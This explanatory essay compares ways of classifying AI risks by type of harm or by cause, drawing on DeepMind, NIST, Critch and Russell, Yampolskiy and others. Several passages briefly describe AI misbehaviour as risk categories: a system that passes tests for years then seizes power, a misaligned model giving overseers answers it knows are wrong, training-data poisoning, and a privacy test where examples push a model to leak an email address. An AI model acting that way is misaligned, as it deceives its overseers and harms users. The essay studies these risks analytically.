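# Sorting AI risks by type or by cause, and what the choice does to regulation and risk registers

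## What does it mean to sort AI risks by type or by cause?

A taxonomy of AI risks sorts the harms AI might cause into named classes. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of these taxonomies. Some sort risks by type, under headings such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud or weapons. Others sort them by cause, according to whether a person or a machine caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it began before or after the system's release. The two approaches can classify the same event very differently. This matters to anyone writing an AI law or keeping a risk register, because both need headings.

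"Risk", "hazard" and "harm" have separate meanings here, though everyday English uses them almost interchangeably. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", in this case one that has to do with developing or deploying AI. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model that can write malware (software for breaking into or damaging computers). The model is a hazard from the day its developer finishes it, even if nobody ever asks it for malware. Harm is the damage itself, to people, property, institutions or the environment, such as a hospital losing its patient records to an attack. The risk is the possibility that the model's malware will be used in such an attack.

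A domain taxonomy groups AI risks by the kind of hazard or harm, while a causal taxonomy groups them by how, when or why they come about. Slattery and colleagues, who gathered published lists of AI risks into a database, found lists of both sorts and could not merge them into one scheme. Specific dangers often had no place in the causal lists, and the causal headings were too broad to be of much use alone. They produced two taxonomies that users can apply together.

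The quality of a classification usually depends on whether its categories overlap and whether they cover everything. The World Health Organization's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) defines a classification as "an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories" for a specific purpose. When categories overlap, a case that fits two of them can be counted twice, and two offices may each assume that the other is dealing with it. A gap in coverage is worse in one respect, because a case that fits no category drops out of the count and nobody notices.

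A classification can nominally cover every case by including a residual class. Medical classifications have "other specified" and "unspecified" classes so that a coder can always put a case somewhere, and the causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues has an "Other" option under each of its headings for the same reason. But a residual class records little about a case beyond the fact that it happened, so a scheme that puts half its cases under "other" achieves full coverage only nominally.

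Only some theories of classification require classes to be exclusive and exhaustive, according to ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization. Slattery and colleagues observed that many lists of AI risks are broad but have overlapping categories, while others are short and leave things out. Their own domain taxonomy permits overlap, so disinformation that someone writes with AI fits under both misinformation and malicious use, and the coder has to choose the closer fit. Their causal taxonomy rules out overlap because each risk gets exactly one value under each heading. Overlap does little harm in an engineer's checklist, where it means spending an extra minute on a repeated danger, but a statute that assigns the same danger to two regulators can cause years of argument.

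### One overdose, three causes

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how many painkiller tablets an adult can safely take in a day, and the chatbot gives a number several times the true maximum. The patient believes it, takes the tablets and ends up in hospital with drug poisoning. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The model may have made a mistake. A chatbot composes its answers from patterns in its training text, and it can produce a wrong number in a confident-sounding sentence. Or someone may have poisoned the training data by planting false dosage tables on websites, expecting the developer to collect them. Or a fraudster may have put a sound model that was already on the market behind a fake clinic's website and instructed it to recommend large doses of a pill the fraudster sells.

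The patient suffers the same harm in all three stories and gets the same treatment on the ward. The causal taxonomy separates the stories by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whose decision or action appears as the cause of the risk: a human, an AI system, or other. Intent is whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, when end users as well as developers use the system.

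| What went wrong | Entity | Intent | Timing | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model erred | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | The developer, by testing answers about doses or by blocking them |
| Someone poisoned the training data | Human | Intentional | Pre-deployment | The developer's data and security staff, by vetting sources |
| A fraudster set the chatbot up to mislead | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | The firm that supplied the model, the website's host, or the police |

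The last column shows why the other three matter in practice. More accuracy testing before release would probably have exposed the plain error. It might have exposed the planted tables, if a tester had asked about that drug. It would not have stopped the fake clinic's false advice, because that came from instructions the fraudster wrote after testing ended.

"Intentional" has a weaker meaning here than it usually does. The fraudster wants sales and may well not want customers to die, but expects the chatbot to mislead people, which is all the definition requires. A criminal court would want to know much more about the fraudster's state of mind.

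The codes also depend on how the source describes the risk, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as presented and tried not to add their own interpretations. If an investigator blamed the first overdose on the developer's careless choice of training data, the entity would change from AI to human and the timing would probably change to pre-deployment. If the investigator instead emphasized the patient's misplaced trust, the entity might be "Other", which covers risks arising between a person and a system. The timing of the poisoning case is also hard to code, because the attacker acted before release and the patient fell ill after it. A coder who gives weight to both moments would enter "Other" for timing.

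Sorting risks by cause therefore needs information that may take a long time to get. A doctor can recognise an overdose the evening it happens, but it could take months to discover that the training data contained planted tables, and perhaps nobody would ever find out.

A list sorted strictly by harm would put all three stories under one heading, such as "physical injury". It would lose the differences in the table, but a good argument for sorting this way is that some protections work whatever the cause. A limit on how many tablets a shop may sell at once, for example, protects the patient in all three stories, even if nobody knows which one is true.

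Real domain taxonomies are rarely so strict. They sort by hazard as well as by harm, so the name of a type can include a good deal about the cause. Among Slattery and colleagues' domain headings, the plain error fits "false or misleading information", though a coder could also defend "overreliance and unsafe use" or "lack of capability or robustness". The planted tables fit the heading for security vulnerabilities and attacks, and the fake clinic fits the one for fraud and scams.

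### How doctors code an injury twice

Medical statisticians dealt with this problem long before anyone compiled lists of AI risks. Their main tool is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the WHO standard that assigns codes to diagnoses and causes of death so that countries can compare them. It describes an injury twice, in one chapter by the harm to the person and in another by its cause. L'Hours explains in *The ICD-10 Classifications of Injuries and External Causes* that the drafters of the tenth revision, which WHO published in 1992, wanted a clear line between the event and its effect on the person. They therefore kept words for wounds out of the chapter on causes and descriptions of events out of the chapter on injuries. The line is imperfect because some words, such as "drowning" and "electrocution", name both a cause and an effect and appear in both chapters.

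A drug overdose shows how the pairing works. The code for the nature of the injury comes from the block T36–T50, poisoning by drugs, medicaments and biological substances. It records what is wrong with the patient. The code for the external cause comes from one of four other blocks:

- X40–X49 is for accidental poisoning, and someone who designs safer packaging would look here.
- X60–X84 is for intentional self-harm by any method, which makes it the block for counting suicides.
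- X85–Y09 is for assault, including neglect and maltreatment.
- Y10–Y34 is for events of undetermined intent, where the record does not settle whether the poisoning was an accident.

Which of the two codes comes first depends on what the record is for. In the American clinical version, under the rules in *ICD-10-CM — Chapter 20*, the external cause always takes second place and can never be the principal diagnosis. That makes sense in a hospital, where the staff are treating a poisoning whoever brought it about. (For some injuries, drug poisoning among them, the American version builds the cause into the T code itself, and the coder then needs no second code, as the chapter notes to *Injury, poisoning and certain other consequences of external causes* allow.)

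Death statistics sort by cause first. For fatal injuries, WHO's definition of the underlying cause of death includes the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the injury. National tables therefore record a fatal overdose as an accident, a suicide or an assault. A ministry that wants to reduce overdose deaths needs to know which, because safer packaging will do little to prevent assaults.

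The current revision, ICD-11, still codes an injury separately from its cause, and 132 countries had reached some stage of adopting it by May 2026, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). A minor head wound, for example, is coded NA00, superficial injury of the head (Find-A-Code, *NA00 Superficial injury of head*). If a car knocked the patient down in the street, the cause is PA00, an unintentional traffic event injuring a pedestrian, in the list under *Chapter 23*. If somebody hit the patient, the cause may be PJ20, which Find-A-Code's *PJ20 Physical maltreatment* defines as non-accidental physical force and allows coders to link to NA00. The nurse who cleans the wound needs only NA00, but a road engineer needs the count of PA00 and a social worker needs to see PJ20.

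L'Hours reports that many people found the traditional cause codes inadequate for injury prevention programmes, though perhaps adequate for death statistics. Several groups proposed schemes with more than one dimension. WHO's advisers doubted that a single chapter could depart so far from the rest of the classification, but the published version has extra digits for where many kinds of event happened (at home, on a farm, in the street) and an optional code for what the person was doing at the time. Knowing that an accidental fall happened at home while the person was resting helps a prevention programme more than knowing only that it was an accidental fall.

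Another limit of a causal classification is that it traces causes back only as far as its designers thought worthwhile. A coder working from the chatbot patient's hospital notes would probably choose accidental poisoning (X40–X49) for all three versions of the story. If the police had uncovered the planted tables or the fake clinic, there might be a case for assault. None of these blocks has a place to record where the patient got the number. The nearest heading, Y60–Y69, covers mishaps during surgical and medical care, but a person at home with a phone is not in anyone's care.

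A statistician can record both codes and decide later which to count. Lawmakers have less freedom because they must decide in advance what a law covers. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a risk register, which is an organisation's list of its risks, usually with the likelihood, impact, owner and controls for each. A rule against deliberate deception would cover the fake clinic and perhaps the planted tables, but not the honest error. A duty to test models before release would cover the error and perhaps the planted tables, but the tests would come too early to catch the fake clinic. A law that named only discrimination and loss of privacy would miss all three, because the patient suffered neither. If a law or register uses only one kind of category, which harms does it miss?

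## How do lists by type of harm work?

A team building a domain taxonomy first collects possible harms, usually from research papers, expert workshops or existing rules, and then groups the ones that seem to belong together. The choice of sources largely determines which harms the list can include, since company policies cover the harms that companies worry about and complaints cover the ones that users notice.

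### DeepMind's six areas

One of the most cited domain taxonomies came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks from language models, the systems behind chatbots, and sorted them into six areas. They finished the work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, shortened the text, kept the six areas and renamed two of them. The 2022 areas are:

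- Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. The model repeats stereotypes or insults from its training text, or works badly in languages such as Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers but little suitable training data.
- Information hazards. The model reveals something true that does damage, such as a private phone number.
- Misinformation harms. The model gives false or poor information, and a wrong drug dose is one of the examples.
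- Malicious uses. People use the model for disinformation, fraud or malware.
- Human-computer interaction harms. People talk to the system as if it were human, and trust it too far or tell it too much.
- Environmental and socioeconomic harms. These include energy use, worse jobs and lost income for artists.

The team held workshops where DeepMind researchers tried to foresee risks, then searched the literature, from philosophy to news reports, for any they had missed. They left out harms from training the models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. They also left out any risk that would need AI several years ahead of what existed in 2021. That limit was sensible for one paper, but those years have now passed, and an organisation that copied the six headings into its risk register will have left out those risks too.

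Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" if language models had already provided evidence of it, or "anticipated" if it had not yet appeared but seemed likely enough to deserve attention. They marked cheaper disinformation as anticipated in the 2021 version of their paper and as observed in the 2022 version. This change seems to reflect a new judgement more than new evidence, since most of the evidence cited in 2022, including a student's fake blog post that made international headlines, was already in the 2021 version.

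Whether a risk was labelled observed or anticipated mattered because the 2022 version covers anticipated risks in less detail, and it still listed fraud and help with cyberattacks as anticipated. A company that planned only for observed risks that year would have had no plan for fraud.

Slattery and colleagues used the 2022 version of the six areas as the starting framework for their own domain taxonomy, partly because it was widely cited and partly because its areas kept appearing in other lists.

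### Three other starting points

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) began with the people harmed. They collected 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and noted every harm they described. They then merged the harms that differed only in name, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", which left five types.

Three of the five types involve unequal treatment, and a hiring system could cause all three. Describing women as poor leaders is a representational harm. Rejecting qualified women is an allocative harm, because it withholds something of value. If the system's speech recogniser often mistranscribes applicants with a certain accent, that is a quality-of-service harm. The other two types are interpersonal harms, such as stalking and harassment, and harms to society at large, such as deeper inequality.

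Shelby and colleagues contrasted their approach with lists of system failures, such as faulty inputs or too little testing. Such lists help engineers look for weak points in a particular technology, but they often reveal little about who will get hurt. Shelby and colleagues presented their taxonomy at a conference in August 2023, and its terms are still in use. An auditing firm's taxonomy from July 2026 has a heading for representational harm and lists unequal quality of service.

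The second design comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance. In 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI, known as NIST AI 600-1. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, describe the profile as an extension for risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It has twelve categories:

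- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that the system presents as fact
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, meaning how people and systems work together
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
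- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that come in with other suppliers' parts

Each category comes with suggested actions for managing the risk. The profile predates the spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has since published a profile that extends the same NIST framework to agents.

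Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) based the third design, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, on rules that governments and companies had already written. They read eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line and without help from a language model, recording each risk the documents named. They grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then grouped those into 16 broader categories, and those into four.

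Unqualified advice is an example of how the grouping worked. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. Zeng and colleagues decided that the two companies were addressing much the same danger and created a category for advice in heavily regulated industries. The chatbot that recommended too many painkillers would belong in this category.

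Working from rules has drawbacks. Zeng and colleagues left out the policies developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because those policies don't prohibit anything that users do. This makes their list a poor guide to dangers that don't involve user misconduct. The list also includes "subverting state power" because a Chinese rule may prohibit it, and Zeng and colleagues warned that enforcing some of these categories amounts to censorship.

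They called the list a work in progress and planned to update it as policies changed. OpenAI's policies had already changed between 2023 and 2024. The first follow-up was *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark (a standard set of tests for AI models) that uses the same four levels of categories.

### What sorting by type is good for

A government that sorts AI risks by type can often assign each one to people who already deal with that kind of harm. Irigoyen and colleagues note, for example, that the US Food and Drug Administration treats some medical AI software as a medical device, and a British white paper asked existing regulators to assess AI risks in their own fields. The fit is only approximate, because many agencies oversee an industry rather than a type of harm. A medical regulator may therefore have to deal with safety, bias and patient privacy problems in the same software.

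Experts also specialise roughly by type of harm. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) bases its categories on the work of auditors, who check AI systems for clients. An auditor needs statistics on applicants to find out whether a hiring system rejects too many women. Judging whether a chatbot demeans a minority requires reading what it writes and asking members of that minority. Both problems are "bias", but they require different skills, so a firm would be wise to give them to different people.

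Another argument for sorting risks by type is that the types can lead to tests, though many lists are too general for this. According to *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), the taxonomies of Weidinger and Shelby are invaluable as overviews but too broad for assessing a particular application. A false statement, for example, may be a serious risk when a user asks about politics but no risk in a short story.

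Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, complain that almost all of the 74 or more existing taxonomies stop at naming risks. They tried to show the remaining steps with one example, the leaking of personal information, using figures from a public benchmark that other researchers had run on GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The testers put an email address into the model's conversation and checked whether the model would later disclose it. With no encouragement, it did so in 0% of trials. The rate rose to 51% after the testers showed it one example of such a disclosure, and to 84% after three.

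Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and these three scored 1, 4 and 5. The worst result sets the grade, so the model got an E, the lowest. Averaging the three rates, which gives 45%, would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model's refusals were reliable against a plain request but failed under very little pressure.

A category can lead to a measurement, but the heading "privacy" was not enough to design this one. Eticas also had to specify how the leak happens. The highest severity starts at a rate of 60% when a model discloses an address that somebody typed into the conversation, but at 30% when it discloses one memorised from its training data, because the user could not have known that the model held it.

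Weidinger and colleagues had made a similar point in 2021. A model may leak a private fact that was in its training data, or correctly infer one from other clues. The victim may not notice any difference, but the remedies differ. Special training methods can limit what a model memorises, while preventing correct guesses may require blocking certain kinds of inference. In both examples, people could use the type of harm to decide what to look for, and the cause to decide how to test for it or prevent it.

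The Eticas evidence is also rather limited. The firm has run its full procedure in only two of its ten categories, privacy and bias, and calls the severity thresholds a first attempt. It publishes the details for a few examples and keeps the rest for its paid work. Its claim to have connected risks with measurements is convincing for leaked email addresses, but someone outside the firm would have to repeat the exercise for a risk such as overreliance on chatbots before the claim was convincing in general.

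### What the experts missed

A list built from people's experiences can include harms that researchers and policymakers did not think to include in their own work. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts dated January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. The model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged the duplicates and arranged the most common ones into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

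Two researchers compared the Reddit list with Slattery and colleagues' 24 subdomains to see what was new. The list fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It included cyberattacks but not weapons development. Reddit users post about what has happened to them, and few can link a change in the balance of power to a particular chatbot.

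The Reddit list also included harms missing from the expert list. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay set by an algorithm. Office workers described managers who ordered them to use AI tools and left them to fix the results. About 8,500 posts were about grief over losing an AI companion, which Weidinger and colleagues had not anticipated, although they had expected people to trust human-like chatbots too much. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a popular model, and in February 2026, when it retired that model for good.

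The harms named in a list can change what a company does. A team that checks its product for "overreliance" will probably add warnings. If the list also includes "grief when we withdraw the product", the team might give users notice and let them save their conversations.

The study is good evidence that a harm exists and that expert lists lack it, but poor evidence of how common the harm is. When the researchers checked a sample of the posts that the model had selected, only 70% were about harm from AI, which suggests that roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts should not have been included. The most common category, with 45% of posts, was user frustration, much of it routine annoyance with software. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than the general public.

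### Causes among the harms

Two of the six DeepMind areas, misinformation and malicious uses, differ mainly in what somebody intended rather than in the kind of harm. In the 2022 version, misinformation is false or poor information "without malicious intent of the user". If the user means to deceive people, the same false sentence counts as disinformation and belongs under malicious uses. That whole area is a cause, since its members, such as fraud, malware and censorship, have only the bad intention in common.

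The three overdoses from the previous section show the effect. The model's accidental error counts as misinformation, and the fake clinic counts as malicious use. The planted dosage tables are harder to classify. Whoever planted them meant harm, but the user was the patient, who did not. A strict reading of the definition therefore puts the planted tables under misinformation, with the accidental error.

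Other harms are also spread over several areas:

| Harm | Areas where it appears | What decides the area |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Misinformation; malicious uses | Whether the user meant to deceive |
| Loss of privacy | Information hazards; malicious uses; human-computer interaction | Whether the model revealed the facts, somebody used it for surveillance, or the user confided in it |
| Stereotyping | Discrimination; human-computer interaction | Whether it came from the training text or from the product's design, such as an assistant with a female persona |

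Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 overview openly gives a "mechanism" for every area alongside the types of harm. But headings that mix harms with causes make incidents hard to count. Suppose a health ministry has ten reports of chatbots giving patients false doses, six caused by error and four by fraudsters. Under the DeepMind headings, six go to misinformation and four to malicious uses, alongside malware and surveillance, so no total shows that ten patients got a false dose. If the ministry enters the frauds under both headings, the misinformation total rises to the correct ten, but the two totals add up to 14.

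Sorting strictly by harm would not eliminate double counting. Shelby and colleagues came closer to a pure list of harms than DeepMind did, and they still found more than one type of harm in about 80% of their articles. A biased hiring system, for example, can both insult people and deny them jobs. This overlap is fairly easy to handle because the ministry can count events and harms separately. But when the headings mix harms with causes, the ministry has to reopen each case to find out which one a heading refers to.

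The other lists also include causes. NIST's category "value chain and component integration" describes where a fault enters a product, and that fault could cause almost any kind of harm. Zeng and colleagues have a category for "operational misuses". Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise lists that treat biased data (a mechanism), discriminatory results (a harm) and a lack of diversity in the development team (a root cause) as the same sort of thing. Yet they also separate deliberate attacks from accidental failures, which is a distinction by cause.

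Even the Reddit list has separate categories for AI errors and deliberate deception, although Rowe and colleagues gave the model no existing taxonomy to copy. This is weaker evidence than it seems that users naturally separate the two, because the researchers told the model to describe the mechanism behind each subcategory, and its training data very probably included expert taxonomies.

The mixture has a good practical defence. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate attacks from failures because they involve different work. One specialist imagines what an enemy would do, and another checks whether the product performs as it should. The remedies that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind suggested divide the same way. For misinformation, they suggested models that look up and cite sources. For disinformation, they mainly suggested limiting and monitoring who uses the model, since better sources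 will not stop a person who wants to lie. A developer deciding whom to hire or what to build next loses little if the list is logically untidy.

The defence is weaker when somebody has to apply the headings to real cases. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that the same text might be entertainment or part of a disinformation campaign, and that finding out which may be impractical or invade the user's privacy. A company that sees only the text cannot tell which heading is right. It can still take both sets of precautions, but if it publishes separate totals for misinformation and malicious use, how it divides cases between them will be partly guesswork.

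## How do lists by cause work?

In DeepMind's six areas, intent separates misinformation from malicious use. In a causal taxonomy, all the categories are separated by how a harm comes about. The designer picks a few questions, such as who acted and whether they meant it, and each combination of answers becomes a category. Two risks with the same answers go in the same category, however different the damage.

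### Yampolskiy's grid

An early causal taxonomy, and to its author's knowledge the first, came from Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. It has two questions. Did the system become dangerous before or after deployment? And what made it dangerous: somebody's deliberate act, a mistake, its surroundings, or changes that the system made to itself? Two timings and four causes give eight pathways, and Yampolskiy found examples for all of them:

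| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A programmer or a hacker sabotages the software during development | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | Researchers extract a complete AI from an alien radio signal | The system improves itself during development and starts to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses a sign in the code, and a system for curing cancer tries to cause it | The system mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly | The system passes every test for years, then seizes power |

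Yampolskiy thought both environmental pathways unlikely, but they show why a grid is useful. An empty cell prompts people to look for causes, such as cosmic rays, that few would think of when listing dangers from memory.

Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the most dangerous cause and the hardest to defend against, because a person who sets out to build a harmful AI can include every other kind of fault on purpose. Most safety research at the time dealt with badly designed systems instead.

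The grid's weak point is timing, which also made the planted dosage tables in the overdose example hard to classify. Yampolskiy puts bugs under mistakes before deployment and undetected bugs under mistakes after deployment, so the same bug fits two cells. He acknowledged that most problems fit several categories, and that the two stages are hard to tell apart for a system that keeps rewriting itself.

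Slattery and colleagues adapted this grid into their headings of entity, intent and timing, partly because it was simple and widely cited. *Astra* (2026) uses much the same headings but divides timing into development, deployment and usage, which puts the fake clinic in a separate stage. It is less helpful on responsibility, because it names the AI system as the responsible entity when a failure is intrinsic to the design. If a health chatbot misled patients because of poor data, *Astra* would therefore name the chatbot as responsible, though only its developer could have collected better data.

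### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 most writers on AI policy used a simpler division, between misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a politician's voice. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the pressures on everybody and how those pressures in turn affect the technology.

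Their historical example is the railway. One disputed explanation of the First World War is that interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one state find another's missile submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself and no AI system took part in the fighting.

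What looks like a plain accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

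The three perspectives lead to different remedies. Someone worried about misuse will try to change bad actors' motives or keep the technology away from them. Someone worried about accidents will want more careful engineers and systems that people can understand. The structural perspective applies where the level of risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved differently. Remedies then have to be collective, such as regulation, legal liability or an agreement between states.

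The Uber crash is hard to classify with this test. A single engineer could have prevented the death by leaving emergency braking on, but another team under the same pressure might well have turned it off too, so the risk of such deaths would have remained. An investigator classifying the crash and a ministry classifying the risk could therefore reasonably choose different categories.

The older terms, "accident" and "misuse", stayed in use. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Krueger (2023) attacked the habit of treating them as the only options. (X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) Krueger thinks that the large majority of this risk is structural, like climate change. To Krueger, "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better,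 while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with very obvious risks that nobody dealt with, which often cause industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed this was a good point about rhetoric, but worried that without the idea of structural risk, people would think developers only needed to be more careful.

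Steven Byrnes defended the distinction itself because, in his experience, newcomers assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about somebody who wants that. They need a word for the case where the people who switched the system on did not want it.

Part of this dispute is about the connotations of a word, and a different word would settle it. The other part is about whether two categories are enough. Krueger is right that they are not, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already proposed a third, structural risk, and Krueger's post recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a primer that draws mostly on their work. Krueger's objection is a good one against schemes with only the two categories, but it is much weaker against schemes that include a structural one.

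Three categories still leave hard cases. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, defined them by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, the people in power did not want it, and it happened through error. Grace then described a likely scenario in which AI gives some people what they want but damages distant or future resources that they do not own or care about. These people did not exactly want the damage, but they did not make an error either.

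### A decision tree about accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, have a category that suits Grace's scenario, which they call wilful indifference. They wanted a taxonomy with no gaps, and they borrowed a method from safety engineers, who draw trees of questions to make sure that they have covered every way a machine can fail. If the answers to each question cover all the possibilities, every case must end up somewhere. Their tree is for AI harms on the scale of a whole society:

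| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Go to 2 |
| 2. Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Go to 3 |
| 3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Go to 4 |
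| 4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | Go to 5 |
| 5. Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Type 6: state weaponisation |

The 2010 "flash crash" is a real example of Type 1. Share-trading programs from many companies interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and no single company was responsible. Critch and Russell criticised Yampolskiy's grid for having no place for such cases, since it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. Their own tree therefore starts with accountability.

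They illustrated most of the other types with invented stories. In the Type 2 story, a company generates hate speech to train its filters, and the collection leaks onto the internet. In the Type 3 story, an email assistant gets more approval from users when it makes them nervous about offending each other, so it learns to make them more nervous. Years pass before everyone notices. If the company's managers had noticed early and carried on because the product was profitable, the same harm would have been classed as Type 4.

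The types also have different remedies. For the email assistant, Critch and Russell recommend that the company measure whether people benefit from the product rather than how much they use it. For wilful indifference, they recommend outside audits and AI systems that an auditor can understand. Type 1 requires the most ambitious measures, including an institution that monitors how algorithms interact worldwide, because no single company could fix the problem or perhaps even see it.

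Covering every case doesn't by itself make a list useful, as Critch and Russell acknowledged. For example, sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but useless.

The tree also doesn't clearly classify harm by people who repurpose somebody else's technology, such as a criminal who puts explosives on a delivery drone. The discussion of Type 5 is mainly about such people, but the tree's questions are about a technology's creators. If the creator is the drone's manufacturer, who intended no harm, the case never reaches Type 5. It does only if the criminal becomes a creator by modifying the drone. The fake clinic would raise the same problem if it misled enough patients to matter to a whole society.

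*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) revised the approach for a single outcome, the killing of all or almost all humans. It sorts scenarios first by whether anyone intended to kill and then, if so, by whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In the earlier tree, only creators could intend harm. A scenario that fits more than one of the five resulting categories goes in the first that fits.

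That rule prevents double counting, but someone still has to decide which category a case fits. In the story for the unintentional category, machines take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and most people starve. Before that, the machines kill some violent protesters "as pests", which a strict reader could see as an AI's intent to kill. The story probably belongs where Critch and Tsimerman put it, because most of the victims die of hunger.

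### DeepMind's argument from remedies

Two other schemes sort risks more directly by what people could do about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, chose four sources of risk that they thought called for intervention:

- Malicious use, such as terrorists designing a virus with AI. They suggest better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.
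- An AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. The remedies are safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.
- Organisational risks, meaning accidents at the organisations that build and use AI. These call for audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.
- Rogue AIs, which people can no longer control. Here they mainly suggest technical research.

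Hendrycks and colleagues describe these causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal. The list is close to Yampolskiy's four columns, except that "environment" now means competitors rather than cosmic rays. One disaster can have two of these causes. If terrorists stole a model from a careless laboratory and used it to design a virus, the theft would be an organisational risk and the attack malicious use.

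The fullest version of the argument comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommended it as the best account of their safety team's overall vision. It has four areas:

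| Area | What happens | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm with the system, against the developer's intent | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with its help | Training the model to refuse, monitoring, limits on access, protection against theft |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | It gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Better oversight during training, then monitoring and restrictions in case training fails |
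| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | Testing, gradual release, automatic safety checks, avoiding extreme stakes |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single change of behaviour would have prevented it | Humanity gradually hands political and economic control to AI | New norms and institutions, different for each problem |

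(Shah, who had defended the word "accident" against Krueger, and his co-authors called the third area "mistakes". Google DeepMind (2025) went back to "accidents" when it announced the paper.)

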